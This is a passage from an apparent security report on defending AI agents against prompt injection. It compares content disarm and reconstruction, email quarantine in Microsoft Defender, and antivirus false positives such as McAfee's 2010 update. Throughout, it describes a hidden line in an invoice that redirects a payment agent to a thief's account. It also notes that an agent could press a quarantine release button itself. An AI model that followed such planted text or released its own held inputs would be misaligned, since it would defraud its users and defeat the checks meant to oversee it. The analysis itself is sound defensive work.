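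The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives ran the most recent test. In September, OPSWAT (2026) announced that Deep CDR had passed all of more than 300 pass-or-fail cases across about 50 file formats. OPSWAT's *Deep CDR Technology Stops 100% of Threats* lists layout, formatting, tables, formulas and structure among the features that the rebuilt files kept. It does not list macros, which the test treated as a threat.

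These results are good evidence that one well-configured product removes the usual attacks, but they are weaker evidence about CDR in general. OPSWAT submitted its product to SE Labs, and neither SecureIQLab's report nor OPSWAT's announcement of the AV-Comparatives result states who paid for the test. The introduction to SecureIQLab's report also calls the product "renowned for its exceptional effectiveness", which is odd wording for an examiner.

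Published test results may leave out products that failed. AV-Comparatives published certification reports only for products that met the requirements of its *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026). If laboratories generally do the same for content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) products, published scores will be high however many products fail.

The number of cases also limits what a perfect score can prove. The 300 cases cover 50 formats, or about six per format. Even if the laboratory had drawn them at random from all attacks, 300 passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Testers choose cases from techniques they know, so the test may miss the ones a determined attacker would look for.

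SecureIQLab's usability scores also count a failure only when a product departs from the policy it was set to follow. If the policy removes macros and a spreadsheet stops working as a result, that counts as a correct result. This is a sensible way to test whether a product obeys its settings, but a company deciding whether to rewrite every file also needs to count the spreadsheets its accountants could no longer use.

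### Dubin's academic systems

Ran Dubin, of Ariel University in Israel, has built and tested CDR systems for several formats. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of PDF Files* (Dubin, 2023) describes PdfCDR, which processed 90% of the malicious PDFs in the test. It quarantined the other 10%, which were encrypted or had abnormal structures. This result is more believable than a string of perfect scores, and it shows why a rewriter needs a second response for files it cannot take apart.

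Dubin measured how closely the rebuilt PDFs looked like the originals. That is a reasonable check for an invoice that someone will read, but it can miss a loss of function, because a form looks the same when its fields have stopped working.

*Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) applies the approach to Rich Text Format, an older word-processing format. Dubin's system, DeepCDR, is separate from OPSWAT's similarly named product. The paper notes that any CDR system must handle each file format separately because the formats differ. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) reports that a similar system for older Word, Excel and PowerPoint files disarmed "most of the threats" and left the files functional. Dubin's *Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (2023) extends the idea to AI models that people share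 online, since attackers can hide malware in a model's weights with little or no effect on how it performs.

The Office paper also qualifies the claim that CDR needs no detection. Sometimes the weakness is in the program that opens the file. For example, a document might contain only permitted elements, but a value in one of them crashes a particular version of Word. A policy against macros would not prevent this. Dubin's system handles these cases by automatically converting published detection rules into rules for removing or rebuilding the dangerous part, so for these attacks it depends on someone having found the weakness and written a detection rule.

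### What CDR breaks

Manuals and support pages describe what sanitisation removes or breaks more openly than test reports do. Glasswall's manual explains what happens to each kind of content when the administrator chooses "sanitise".

| Content | Result of the "sanitise" setting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Office macros | Removed from the document |
| Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind | Whole sheets removed from newer Excel files; older Excel files blocked |
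| Tracked changes | Final version kept, history removed |
| Speaker notes in presentations | Removed |
| Interactive PDF forms | Removed or flattened |
| Digital signatures in PDFs | Appearance can remain, but the signature no longer works |
| Text, sheets or slides hidden with Office's own tools | Made visible |

Some of these losses, such as a missing sheet, are easy to notice, but others are not. If the policy allows comments in a Word document but removes metadata, a comment can remain but be empty. A reader might assume that the author left it blank.

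Macros cause the most obvious trouble because many businesses depend on them. Broadcom's *"Macro code was removed by Symantec Disarm" string is found* is for customers who open a document and find that sentence where the macro should be. Broadcom says the product is working as intended. It suggests temporarily switching the feature off, quarantining such messages instead, exempting certain users, or sending the file by another channel. All of these except quarantine let files with macros reach people without CDR, and such files are the main reason for having it.

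Digital signatures are harder to reconcile with rebuilding. A signature is a mathematical proof that a particular person or organisation approved a file's exact contents. Rebuilding changes the contents, so the proof fails even if every visible word is the same. Glasswall's software removes the cryptographic data but can preserve the signature's image, the signer's name and the date. The company then receives an invoice that looks signed but contains no proof of who signed it. For a payment request, that proof may matter more than anything else in the file. The obvious remedy is to check the signature before rebuilding the file and record the result.

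Files that a CDR system can't recognise cause a different kind of failure. Forcepoint's product supports only certain formats, according to Digital Marketplace's *Zero Trust Content Disarm and Reconstruction (ZTCDR)*. The administrator has to decide whether to block everything else or let it through unchanged. The same choice arises for files embedded in a document. Glasswall's "allow" setting copies unsupported embedded files unaltered into the new Office document, so a document that has gone through CDR can still contain unsanitised files.

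Blocking unknown files can stop harmless ones. Broadcom's *Votiro Content Disarm & Reconstruction submitted files are not recognised* describes users who could not download an ordinary PDF. The website used Cloudflare, which protects sites from automated traffic, and it first sent a script to check whether the visitor was human. Votiro's scanner received the script instead of the PDF, could not analyse it and blocked the download. Broadcom suggests, among other fixes, asking the site's owner to allow Broadcom's servers or exempting the site from scanning. An agent that fetches web pages could easily run into the same problem.

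CDR software can itself be vulnerable because it has to parse every hostile file it receives. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, published by the US defence research agency DARPA, discusses errors that arise when data contains conflicting descriptions of an object's size or content, since different parts of a system may rely on different descriptions. Such parsing errors have led to critical vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that exposed the memory of web servers. In CDR, the sanitiser could check one version of an object while Word opens another. Bratus recommends using a machine-readable definition of the format to generate the code that validates and reconstructs incoming data, so that the code matches the definition.

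### Keeping the original

Many of these losses are less serious if the company keeps the original file. OPSWAT says the last step of its Deep CDR process delivers the rebuilt file and quarantines the original. Fortinet's firewalls let the administrator save the original to a disk or to a connected analysis system, and the manual, *Content disarm and reconstruction*, notes that people can retrieve it after a false positive. But by default, the firewalls discard the original. An administrator who switches on CDR without changing that setting may not discover that the originals are gone until someone needs a macro back.

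In the cost model, the loss from rewriting is smaller when the original can be recovered. If the printer's spreadsheet arrives without its macro, the company can ask for the original and lose only the time that takes. Most recipients will never ask, because the rebuilt file is good enough. This takes less work than holding every file for review, since people review only the originals that someone wants.

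Restoring the original file also brings back whatever the sanitiser removed, including anything dangerous, and the person who releases it can make the same mistakes as any other reviewer. An attacker could exploit this by sending a document that is useless without its macro, so that the recipient requests the original. If a company restores files on request without checking them, sanitisation does little more than delay the attack.

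Recipients can ask for an original only if they realise something is missing. Fortinet's software adds a cover page to each processed file by default, and Symantec's replaces the macro with a sentence. Fortinet's also has a mode that identifies files it could disarm but leaves them unchanged. Before switching CDR on, an administrator could use this mode to estimate how many files CDR would alter.

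Avigdor points out that a company can also rescan stored originals later, when antivirus tools can recognise more threats, to find out how many of the files CDR altered were actually malicious. The company could then estimate from its own mail the chance that a file is hostile, which is an input to the cost model that CISA's risk scores don't provide. Glasswall's software records a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of both the input and the output file. A company can use the hashes to show which original a rebuilt file came from, but not to restore the sender's signature.

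### New Zealand's rules for government networks

New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) sets rules for files that cross between networks of different security levels. *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the November 2025 edition of GCSB's security manual, says agencies should convert all data that crosses the boundary and, if conversion is not appropriate, sanitise suitable types of file. GCSB says sanitisation is less secure than conversion, though agencies can combine the two.

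GCSB's examples of conversion include turning a Word document into a PDF, a presentation into a series of JPEG images, a spreadsheet into a CSV file, or a PDF into plain text. Its examples of sanitisation include removing JavaScript from a PDF, or location data and other metadata from a photograph. GCSB prefers conversion because it separates the data from the format that presents it, which often removes or disrupts an attack. A sanitiser keeps as much of the original file as it can, so it may also keep an attack it wasn't configured to remove.

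GCSB uses "must" in its rule on suspicious data, which makes it stricter than the rule on conversion, where it uses "should". At every classification level, agencies must block, quarantine or drop suspicious data until "a trusted source other than the originator" has reviewed and approved it. Agencies should also block files that they cannot inspect and raise an alert. They must block all executable programs and active content from entering networks classified Confidential or higher.

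The requirement for a different approver fits the invoice example closely. The thief controls the printer's mail system, so if an employee replied to ask whether the new bank details were genuine, the thief might say yes. The employee would have to call the printer on a number the company already had. Many mail systems let the recipient or an administrator release a held message, though the rules vary.

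The manual also addresses the failures that product manuals describe. Archives can exhaust a filter's memory, processor or disk, so it can set limits and block any archive that exceeds them. Filters should verify digital signatures before letting content through. Agencies should also have a process for exceptions, because people sometimes legitimately need a file that the filter has stopped.

The preference for conversion makes sense for a government protecting classified networks, where an attack could do enormous harm and a clumsy PDF matters little by comparison. In the cost model too, a larger loss from an attack justifies giving up more usefulness. A design studio that needs to edit its clients' files would have good reason to reverse the ranking. GCSB doesn't present trial data for its ranking, so the ranking is best read as expert judgement about a setting with very high stakes.

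### From files to sentences

Some of this practice transfers directly to AI agents. An agent's defence can check a file's type, refuse files it cannot parse, keep the original and verify a signature before rewriting. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, checks file types by their magic bytes and strips active content by default. It also extracts comments, annotations and metadata along with the main text, because attackers can hide instructions in any of them. It reads text inside images with optical character recognition.

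Removing comments, metadata and speaker notes leaves fewer places to hide an injection, and a company loses little if its agent never needs them. But most CDR is designed to deliver the main text unchanged. Fortinet advertises that its product removes active content from a file "without affecting the integrity of its textual content". If the planted line in the printer's invoice is part of the text, it still reaches the agent.

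Test scores for CDR are therefore weak evidence about prompt injection. OPSWAT's announcement uses "AI assisted malicious content" to mean threats that attackers created or adapted with AI, which is different from text meant to steer an agent. Czarny, OPSWAT's chief executive, argues that companies need CDR before AI systems read their files, partly because the AI reads a file's content as text instead of as a threat. That is a good reason to remove malware from those files, but it also means that the text itself can be the attack, which removing malware doesn't prevent.

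Methods that protect a person may do nothing for an agent. Glasswall's software has a setting that makes hidden text visible, but an agent that extracts all of a document's text would have read the hidden line anyway. This could still help a human reviewer notice the line before deciding whether to release the invoice. But the manual limits the setting to the hiding methods that Office itself provides, which may not include white type on a white background.

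Two of GCSB's examples of conversion would have opposite effects on that white line. Turning the invoice into an image and reading it with character recognition would probably lose the line, because white letters are invisible on a white page. Turning it into plain text would keep the line but remove its colour, the only sign that it was hidden. Plain text is among the safest formats for avoiding macros, but it can still carry a prompt injection. If the attacker wrote the line in ordinary black type, both conversions would keep it.

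File formats, unlike sentences, define their active parts. The Word format has a designated place for macros, and the PDF format has one for JavaScript, so an administrator can remove all of either without judging what each one is for. The sentence "Please use our new account" can be a routine notice or an attempted theft, and neither its wording nor its position shows which.

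## What happens to mail held in quarantine

Quarantine gives someone who knows the printing firm time to look at a message about a new bank account. That person may be able to tell whether it is a routine notice or an attempted theft. Mail systems have quarantined messages for years, and both ordinary office workers and specialists review them. Microsoft Defender for Office 365, a security service for companies that keep their mailboxes with Microsoft, is a useful example because Microsoft publishes its settings in detail.

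### From verdict to expiry

When the printer's email arrives, the filter gives it a verdict, such as spam or phishing, and the company's policy determines what happens next. Administrators can keep the default policy or switch to a stricter preset, either Standard or Strict. The table shows the actions Microsoft lists for each verdict, the release rights from its guide for mailbox users, and the holding periods from its *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365*. "Bulk" means newsletters and other mass mailings.

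| Verdict | Default policy | Standard | Strict | Who can release it | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine | Recipient | 15 days by default, 30 in the presets |
| Spam | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine | Recipient | Same |
| High-confidence spam | Junk folder | Quarantine | Quarantine | Recipient | Same |
| Phishing | Junk folder | Quarantine | Quarantine | Recipient | Same |
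| High-confidence phishing | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine | Administrator only | Same |
| Malware | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine | Administrator only | 30 days |

Sending a message to the junk folder is weaker than quarantining it, because the message still reaches the mailbox. A person will probably ignore it there, but an agent with access to the whole mailbox might read it like any other message, so a company has to decide whether its agents can open that folder.

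Recipients may get a notification that lists their held messages. According to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*, administrators can schedule these notifications every four hours, daily or weekly. Even on the fastest schedule, an employee may wait slightly more than four hours to learn that an invoice was held.

Many employees aren't told when their mail is quarantined. The default policy leaves notifications off, except at some companies that had enabled an older version of them before Microsoft introduced quarantine policies in mid-2021. The Standard setting turns them on for phishing and high-confidence spam, and Strict turns them on for all spam and phishing messages that recipients can release. None of these settings notifies recipients about malware or high-confidence phishing.

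An employee who can see a held message can preview it before deciding what to do with it. Microsoft offers one view of the formatted message with its links disabled and another in plain text. The plain-text view would probably expose the line of white text in the printer's invoice. The employee can then delete the message or, depending on the policy, release it or ask an administrator to release it. If nobody acts before the holding period ends, the system permanently deletes the message.

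A quarantined message that nobody reviews ends up blocked. In the cost model's invented case, a harmless input is worth 10 and the reviewer misses 20% of attacks. If nobody reviews half of the held items, the cost of quarantine rises from 2.61 to 5.89 per item, halfway to the cost of blocking. If a harmless input is worth only 1, leaving half of the items unreviewed lowers the cost from 2.20 to 1.56, because blocking already had a lower cost than using that reviewer.

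### Why recipients can't release the riskiest mail

In Microsoft's system, employees can release a quarantined message that the filter has classed as phishing, but not one it has classed as high-confidence phishing or malware. Administrators can't override this rule. Even if they give employees the right to release such messages, employees can only request a release.

Microsoft explains the rule only briefly, calling the default rights "historical" and associating full access with "less harmful" messages. The cost model suggests a better reason. In the invented case, a reviewer who missed 5% of attacks was worth consulting only when a flagged input had less than about a 7.6% chance of being hostile. A high-confidence verdict should be right far more often than that. Malware can also do great damage, and the limit falls as the loss from an attack grows.

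The recipient is also the person the attacker is trying to fool. An employee expecting an invoice has good reason to release a fake one. Requiring an administrator's approval adds a reviewer the message wasn't written to persuade. New Zealand's rule on suspicious data similarly requires approval from someone other than the originator.

But the administrator may know nothing about the printing company. An administrator can study the message's headers, which record its route, and check whether other employees received the same message. Neither check would help much against a thief who writes from the company's real mail system. The accounts department is better placed to find out whether the company has changed banks. A request for release shows that an employee wants the message, but not that the message is genuine.

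The rule applies to attacks on agents because Microsoft's new filter classifies a detected prompt injection as high-confidence phishing. Under the default settings, the employee who asked the agent to pay the printer would not see the quarantined email or get a notification about it. Unless an administrator found it first, the employee might learn of the problem only when the printer asked about the money, and the email would be gone if that took more than 15 days.

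Reviewing these messages takes administrators' time, and some recent changes have added to the work. Microsoft (2025) announced that, from early 2026, administrators would have to release a held message separately for each recipient. If the printer had sent the invoice to 12 employees, the administrator would have 12 entries to handle. Petri reports that Microsoft had earlier extended the holding period for suspected malware from 15 to 30 days because customers wanted more time to review it. This suggests that 15 days was too short for some companies, though it doesn't show how long a typical review takes.

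Privacy rules can limit what a reviewer sees. Administrators without a permission introduced in spring 2026 can see a held message's metadata but not its content, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in PUPUWEB (2026). Those who already had access to content kept it. The restriction is sensible for mail that may contain medical or personal details, but an administrator who sees only the sender and subject of the printer's email can't find the planted line.

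Administrators can also release messages in bulk. Microsoft's *Quarantined messages FAQ* gives a limit of 100 at a time in the ordinary portal and 200,000 in a more advanced tool. Bulk release is the right way to undo a faulty filter rule, but nobody can read 200,000 messages first, so the administrator has to trust that everything the rule caught was harmless.

### Delivering the message with a warning or without its attachment

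A mail system can also deliver a doubtful message with a warning. Microsoft's presets add a safety tip when someone writes to a recipient for the first time. Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, can put a question mark on the sender's photo when the sender's address appears to be false. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2022) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and found that email warnings worked well.

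These two warnings wouldn't help with the printer's email, which comes from a familiar sender at a genuine address. An agent that reads only the text of a message may also miss warnings such as a question mark on a photo.

Microsoft's Safe Attachments feature opens each attachment in a sealed test environment, which typically takes up to 15 minutes. With the "Block" setting, the recipient gets nothing until the scan has finished. The "Dynamic Delivery" setting reduces the delay by sending the body of the message immediately, with a placeholder for each attachment. If the scan finds nothing, the attachment replaces the placeholder. If it finds malware, the system quarantines the message.

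Microsoft recommends Block in both presets. *Safe attachments*, a configuration template from Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, uses Dynamic Delivery instead. Either choice is defensible for human readers, who can usually read a covering note and can preview most PDFs and Office documents during the scan.

The placeholder can cause other software to miss the real attachment. Microsoft describes this happening with Dynamics 365, a business program that can copy emails and their attachments into a company's records. Dynamic Delivery creates two versions of a message with the same identifier, first without the attachment and then with it. Dynamics 365 copies only one message per identifier to avoid duplicates, so if it checks the mailbox during the scan, it saves the version with the placeholder and may never collect the real attachment. Microsoft's solution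 is to use another setting, such as Block.

An agent could easily make the same mistake. It might open the printer's email during the scan, find no invoice and tell the employee that the printer forgot to attach it. Worse, Dynamic Delivery holds only the attachment, so if the planted line is in the body of the email, the agent receives it at once.

Microsoft's filter can also move messages to quarantine after delivery, a feature called zero-hour auto purge. This works for people because they often leave mail unread for hours. An agent that checks a mailbox every minute may follow a planted instruction before the filter reclassifies the email, and quarantining the email afterward won't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

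Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* describes an optional setting, introduced in August 2026, that quarantines a message when the scanner can't open its password-protected attachment. People often protect sensitive documents this way, so the setting will quarantine many legitimate messages. Quarantine is still reasonable here, since the recipient may know the password and whether to expect the file.

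### When the filter is wrong

Microsoft's filter held legitimate business mail from 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026 to 14:00 UTC on 12 February, according to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the notice that closed the incident. To catch more sophisticated spam and phishing, Microsoft had updated a rule that examined web links, but the new rule also caught harmless mail. *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026) reports that a software error flagged thousands of legitimate links and also affected Teams, Microsoft's chat service.

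Microsoft released the held messages over several days. On 11 February, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* (2026) reported that only some had reached their recipients. In its final notice, Microsoft described the last releases as a "small portion" of the total and told customers to expect the messages in their mailboxes.

Quarantine let Microsoft undo the error, as intended. The incident lasted seven and a half days, half the default holding period. But administrators can set that period as low as one day, and a company that had set it to less than a week could have lost messages before Microsoft finished. Some messages, such as invoices, are still useful when they arrive late, but an invitation to a meeting on 6 February is useless if it arrives after the meeting.

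emailexpert reported that the filter had labelled the messages as high-confidence phishing and that administrators had far more messages to review and release. If so, most recipients at companies with default settings would have seen nothing in their own quarantine and received no notification. They could have found out only from a sender, a colleague or a news story.

Similar errors had happened before. In September 2025, according to Cybersecurity News, Microsoft's filter mistook links nested inside other links for threats, blocked them and quarantined some messages. IBTimes UK describes a May 2025 incident in which a machine learning model marked mail from Gmail as spam. Because one faulty rule or model can affect so much mail, false positives arrive in bursts, and a reviewer who can manage the usual dozen held messages may suddenly have several hundred.

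Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Outlook and Hotmail services began rejecting legitimate business mail on 5 November 2026. Most of it came from domains without DMARC, a published policy that tells mail systems how to handle messages that fail checks on the sender's identity. Microsoft confirmed the error, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* (2026).

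Microsoft couldn't fix this by releasing messages from quarantine, because a system that rejects a message normally keeps no copy. The senders had to send their messages again. But a rejected message normally produces a bounce notice, so the sender knows to try something else. If the printer's email goes into quarantine, the printer has no reason to suspect that it didn't arrive. An agent's defence could avoid both problems by keeping the original and telling someone about it.

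After a false positive, the easiest way to prevent another is to exempt the sender from the filter, which employees can do by adding the sender to their safe list from the quarantine page. But in its recommended settings, Microsoft calls adding domains to the company-wide allowed list "a bad idea", because attackers could then send mail that the filter would otherwise stop.

Attackers benefit from such exceptions. Touil's *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that customers' exceptions applied to 63% of emails that impersonated business services in September 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) also links these emails to the risks of overriding security settings. The 63% figure doesn't measure how many exceptions began as a response to a false positive, but it shows that a temporary fix can leave a large security gap.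 In the invoice example, a permanent exception for the printer would let the thief's email through.

### What nobody has measured well

There seem to be no good public figures on how quarantine performs in ordinary use. The most useful would be the share of held mail that is harmless, the share that nobody looks at, the usual time to release, and the share of released messages that turn out to be hostile. Even for the February incident, Microsoft's closing notice refers only to "some users" and gives no count of messages. Without these figures, nobody can put a reliable value on the reviewer in the cost model.

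Microsoft records every action that administrators and users take on quarantined mail, so a company could itself measure how long messages waited before someone released them and how many expired with no decision. The count of expired messages would overstate neglect, because it would include messages that someone previewed and deliberately left alone.

The share of messages released is a poor substitute for a false positive rate. Employees leave many harmless messages, such as newsletters, in quarantine because they don't want them, and they may release some hostile messages that they want to read. Microsoft also warns that other companies' security software can press the buttons in quarantine notifications at random, releasing messages that no person chose to release. A specialist could measure the rate better by checking a random sample of held messages, including those that nobody released.

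### How well people judge email

Phishing research gives some idea of how accurately recipients would judge quarantined mail. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) asked people whether emails were phishing and what they would do with them. Participants behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because they were not very good at telling phishing from legitimate email. More cautious recipients would release fewer attacks from quarantine but also reject more legitimate mail.

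People are also worse at catching attacks when attacks are rare. In a study by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the group, and were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. *Hacking the Human* links this result to the prevalence effect, in which people become worse at spotting something they rarely see.

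In quarantine, this effect could lead reviewers to delete honest messages or release hostile ones. If a filter is nearly always right, honest messages are rare, and a reviewer used to deleting everything may delete those too. If only 8% of held inputs are hostile, as in the invented case, a reviewer who has just released 20 harmless ones may release the next without much thought. February's incident would have put administrators in this second position, with hundreds of wrongly held messages and possibly a real phishing email among them.

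Neither experiment tested quarantine. A recipient who opens a held message knows that a filter has already flagged it, which should make them more suspicious. They may also know things that participants in an experiment don't, such as whether the company has ordered any printing this month. But a quarantine notification arrives during a working day, when the recipient is busy and may simply want the invoice.

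Training may not help much. Lain and colleagues found that the usual kind, which shows employees a lesson after they fall for a simulated attack, didn't make them more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. Collective reporting was more useful. When the company added a button for reporting suspicious mail, employees together identified new phishing campaigns quickly, and the extra work was acceptable. This suggests pooling reviewers' judgements across a company, so that once one employee finds the planted line, others can't release the same email. Pooling helps less when only one person receives the attack.

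### Holding an input in the middle of an agent's task

Quarantine works only if the reviewer knows the context, the item can wait and someone has time to read what the filter holds. Mail often meets these conditions, but an agent's inputs may not, even in ordinary office work.

The employee who asked the agent to pay the printer knows the printer and can phone to check the account number. If the same agent compares paper prices on 30 websites, the employee probably hasn't chosen or read those sites and can't say what should be on them. An administrator would know even less. A reviewer could still notice an obvious command to an AI system, but would be no better than the detector at judging a plausible false price.

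Waiting is easier for some tasks than others. An agent that pays a month's invoices overnight can set the printer's invoice aside, pay the others and return to it after an employee has checked it. An agent answering a customer in a live chat can't wait four hours for someone to read a notification. Even when an agent can wait, it has to save its work and check what has changed before it resumes. By then, a price may have expired, or another employee may have paid the bill.

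The agent also needs to know that the held email exists. The Dynamics 365 fault happened because software treated a temporary placeholder as the final version. A defence could give the agent a short notice that one email is being held for review, without including any of the email's text. The agent could then tell the employee that the task is incomplete, instead of reporting that no invoice arrived.

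Volume may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a company's agents carry out 200 tasks a day and read 50 harmless inputs in each. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would hold about 100 of them a day, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than three hours. The number of emails a single employee produces is limited, but a company can double its agents' tasks in a day without hiring anyone to review the extra inputs.

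A machine could do part of the reviewing. Microsoft (2025) describes an AI system, since launched, that grades the phishing messages customers report and explains its verdicts in plain language. A second check like this can handle many messages and return verdicts quickly. But it can't verify whether the printer has changed banks unless the company gives it access to that information, and because it has to read the suspicious text, an attacker may be able to manipulate it too.

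The holding period would also need to be much shorter than 15 days for most agent tasks, and the designer has to decide what happens when it ends. If the system released the item automatically, an attacker could succeed by waiting for a weekend. Rejecting the item is safer and matches what mail systems do, but the task then fails just as it would if the defence had blocked the input. For an overnight payment run, the agent could leave the printer's invoice unpaid until the employee returns on Monday.

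Mail systems send the recipient a notification with a button that releases the quarantined message. An agent that can read the mailbox and follow links might press the button itself, as security software sometimes does. The agent's designer should instead require the employee to approve the release somewhere the agent can't reach.

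## When antivirus software blocked the wrong file

A mail filter usually holds messages before anyone relies on them. Antivirus software also checks files that a computer already uses, and when it flags one, it often acts without asking anyone. It commonly moves the file to a quarantine folder, where no program can open it until someone restores it. The owner can review that decision afterwards, but only if the computer still works without the file.

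### McAfee's update of 21 April 2010

Antivirus companies regularly send out new definitions, which their software uses to recognise malware. McAfee released its definitions in numbered DAT files, almost every day. At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, it released number 5958, which added a detection for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) quotes a McAfee statement from that day, in which the company said the detection had passed its quality testing.

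The detection also matched svchost.exe, a genuine part of Windows that runs many of the system's services, including networking. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software misidentified the file as the virus and quarantined or deleted it. The computers then restarted repeatedly, lost their network connection or crashed with a blue error screen.

According to McAfee, the update did no harm at companies that had left the "Scan Processes on Enable" setting off, which was the default. If so, it harmed only customers who had chosen a stricter check than the standard one.

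Many large organisations used a central McAfee console, ePolicy Orchestrator, to send updates to every computer on their network. In a same-day bulletin from the SANS Internet Storm Center, *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, Bruneau (2010) wrote that the console appeared to have spread the faulty file faster. Administrators couldn't use the console to undo the damage because the affected computers were offline.

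McAfee refused to say how many computers had failed. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* gives the company's estimate that less than 0.5% of its business customers were affected, and outside guesses of up to 300,000 computers. Those figures may be compatible, since McAfee said it protected 60 million business users, and 0.5% of 60 million is 300,000. But McAfee's estimate was a share of customers, not computers, and one customer could be a university with thousands of computers.

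Even if the update affected only a small share of McAfee's customers, a single hospital could lose a large share of its computers. Reed (2010) reported in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers went down at the university's health system and medical school. The Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010) put the share at the University of Kentucky's hospital at about 40%. According to an account carried by Fox News (2015), about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery that day and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas. Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

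The Michigan hospitals said patient care did not suffer, because staff could share the computers that still worked or switch to paper. The Kentucky hospital used a procedure it had already planned for computer failures.

### Why the quarantine was hard to reverse

In principle, an administrator could restore svchost.exe with a few clicks. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* lists the steps: open McAfee's program, go to the quarantine list, right-click the file and choose "Restore". But the administrator first had to install EXTRA.DAT, a small correction that suppressed the false detection, because otherwise the software could flag the restored file again.

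Affected computers couldn't download the correction because they needed svchost.exe to reach the internet. McAfee told customers to download its repair tool on a working computer and carry it over on portable media. For many people that meant a USB drive, but USB also depended on the missing file, according to BetaNews' *One very false positive*. McAfee also mailed the software to customers who couldn't download it, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010).

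In many offices, technicians had to visit every affected computer. They started each one in Windows' safe mode, copied in the correction, replaced svchost.exe if it was missing, and restarted the computer. The head of one technology company estimated that this took 30 minutes per computer. At that rate, fixing Michigan's 8,000 computers would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

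One of Bruneau's readers found a faster method. He set up a script that copied the correction from a server each time a computer restarted, so computers stuck in the restart loop received it too. The script worked only on computers where McAfee's software had not yet deleted or moved svchost.exe.

McAfee's customers needed the quarantined file to get the correction that would let them release it safely. The printer's email doesn't create this problem, because an administrator can release it from quarantine without needing anything in it.

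### What the mistake cost

McAfee's own costs are the best documented. In its first-quarter results, McAfee (2010) forecast that the update would reduce the next quarter's earnings by one to two cents per share, or roughly $1.6 million to $3.2 million across its approximately 158 million shares. RTTNews' *McAfee Q2 Profit Up 38%, Tops Estimate; Guides Q3* later reported second-quarter revenue of $489.2 million, about $6.1 million less than it would have been without the incident.

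Customers' losses are much less clear. If the guess of 300,000 computers was right and each took half an hour to repair, the repairs took 150,000 hours. That leaves out postponed operations, lost business and the time employees spent waiting. McAfee offered to reimburse "reasonable expenses" for repairs, but IEEE Spectrum noted that the offer seemed to exclude such consequential losses. Virus Bulletin still thought the offer unusual, because security companies had rarely covered damage from false positives, though they had sometimes insured customers against malware that got through.

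The failure also helped other attackers. Prince (2010), in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, reported that criminals had planted malicious pages in the Google results people saw when they searched for help. One researcher found three in the top ten results. Some of the malicious pages offered fake antivirus software.

McAfee soon blamed a recent change to its test environment, as AFP's *McAfee* (2010) reported. According to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an IT worker's account of a meeting with a McAfee engineer, another engineer had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back. The tests then missed the fault on XP Service Pack 3. McAfee also had no quick way to recall a bad file once it had copied the file to its many download servers. This account is second-hand, but it fits McAfee's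 public explanation.

### Later failures in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, has since failed several times for different reasons. On 13 January 2023, Microsoft released a faulty version of a rule meant to stop macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions. The new version also matched shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the Start menu or taskbar, and Defender deleted them. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* lists Chrome, Slack and Adobe Acrobat among the affected programs.

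According to *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), the fault affected only customers who had set the rule to block and had installed one of four faulty updates. Those who had set it to "audit", which records matches without acting on them, kept their shortcuts. Microsoft released a corrected update at 18:03 UTC the same day, according to an AppRiver status notice, but the update didn't restore what Defender had deleted.

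Microsoft therefore had to write a recovery script as well. By 23 January, version 5.0 of the script could recover shortcuts from backup copies that Windows keeps. Woodgate promised to recreate Start menu links for only a "significant sub-set" of the affected applications, and suggested repairing the others one by one. He did not say how many computers were affected or estimate the cost. The failure was much milder than McAfee's because most of the lost files were shortcuts and administrators could send the script over the network.

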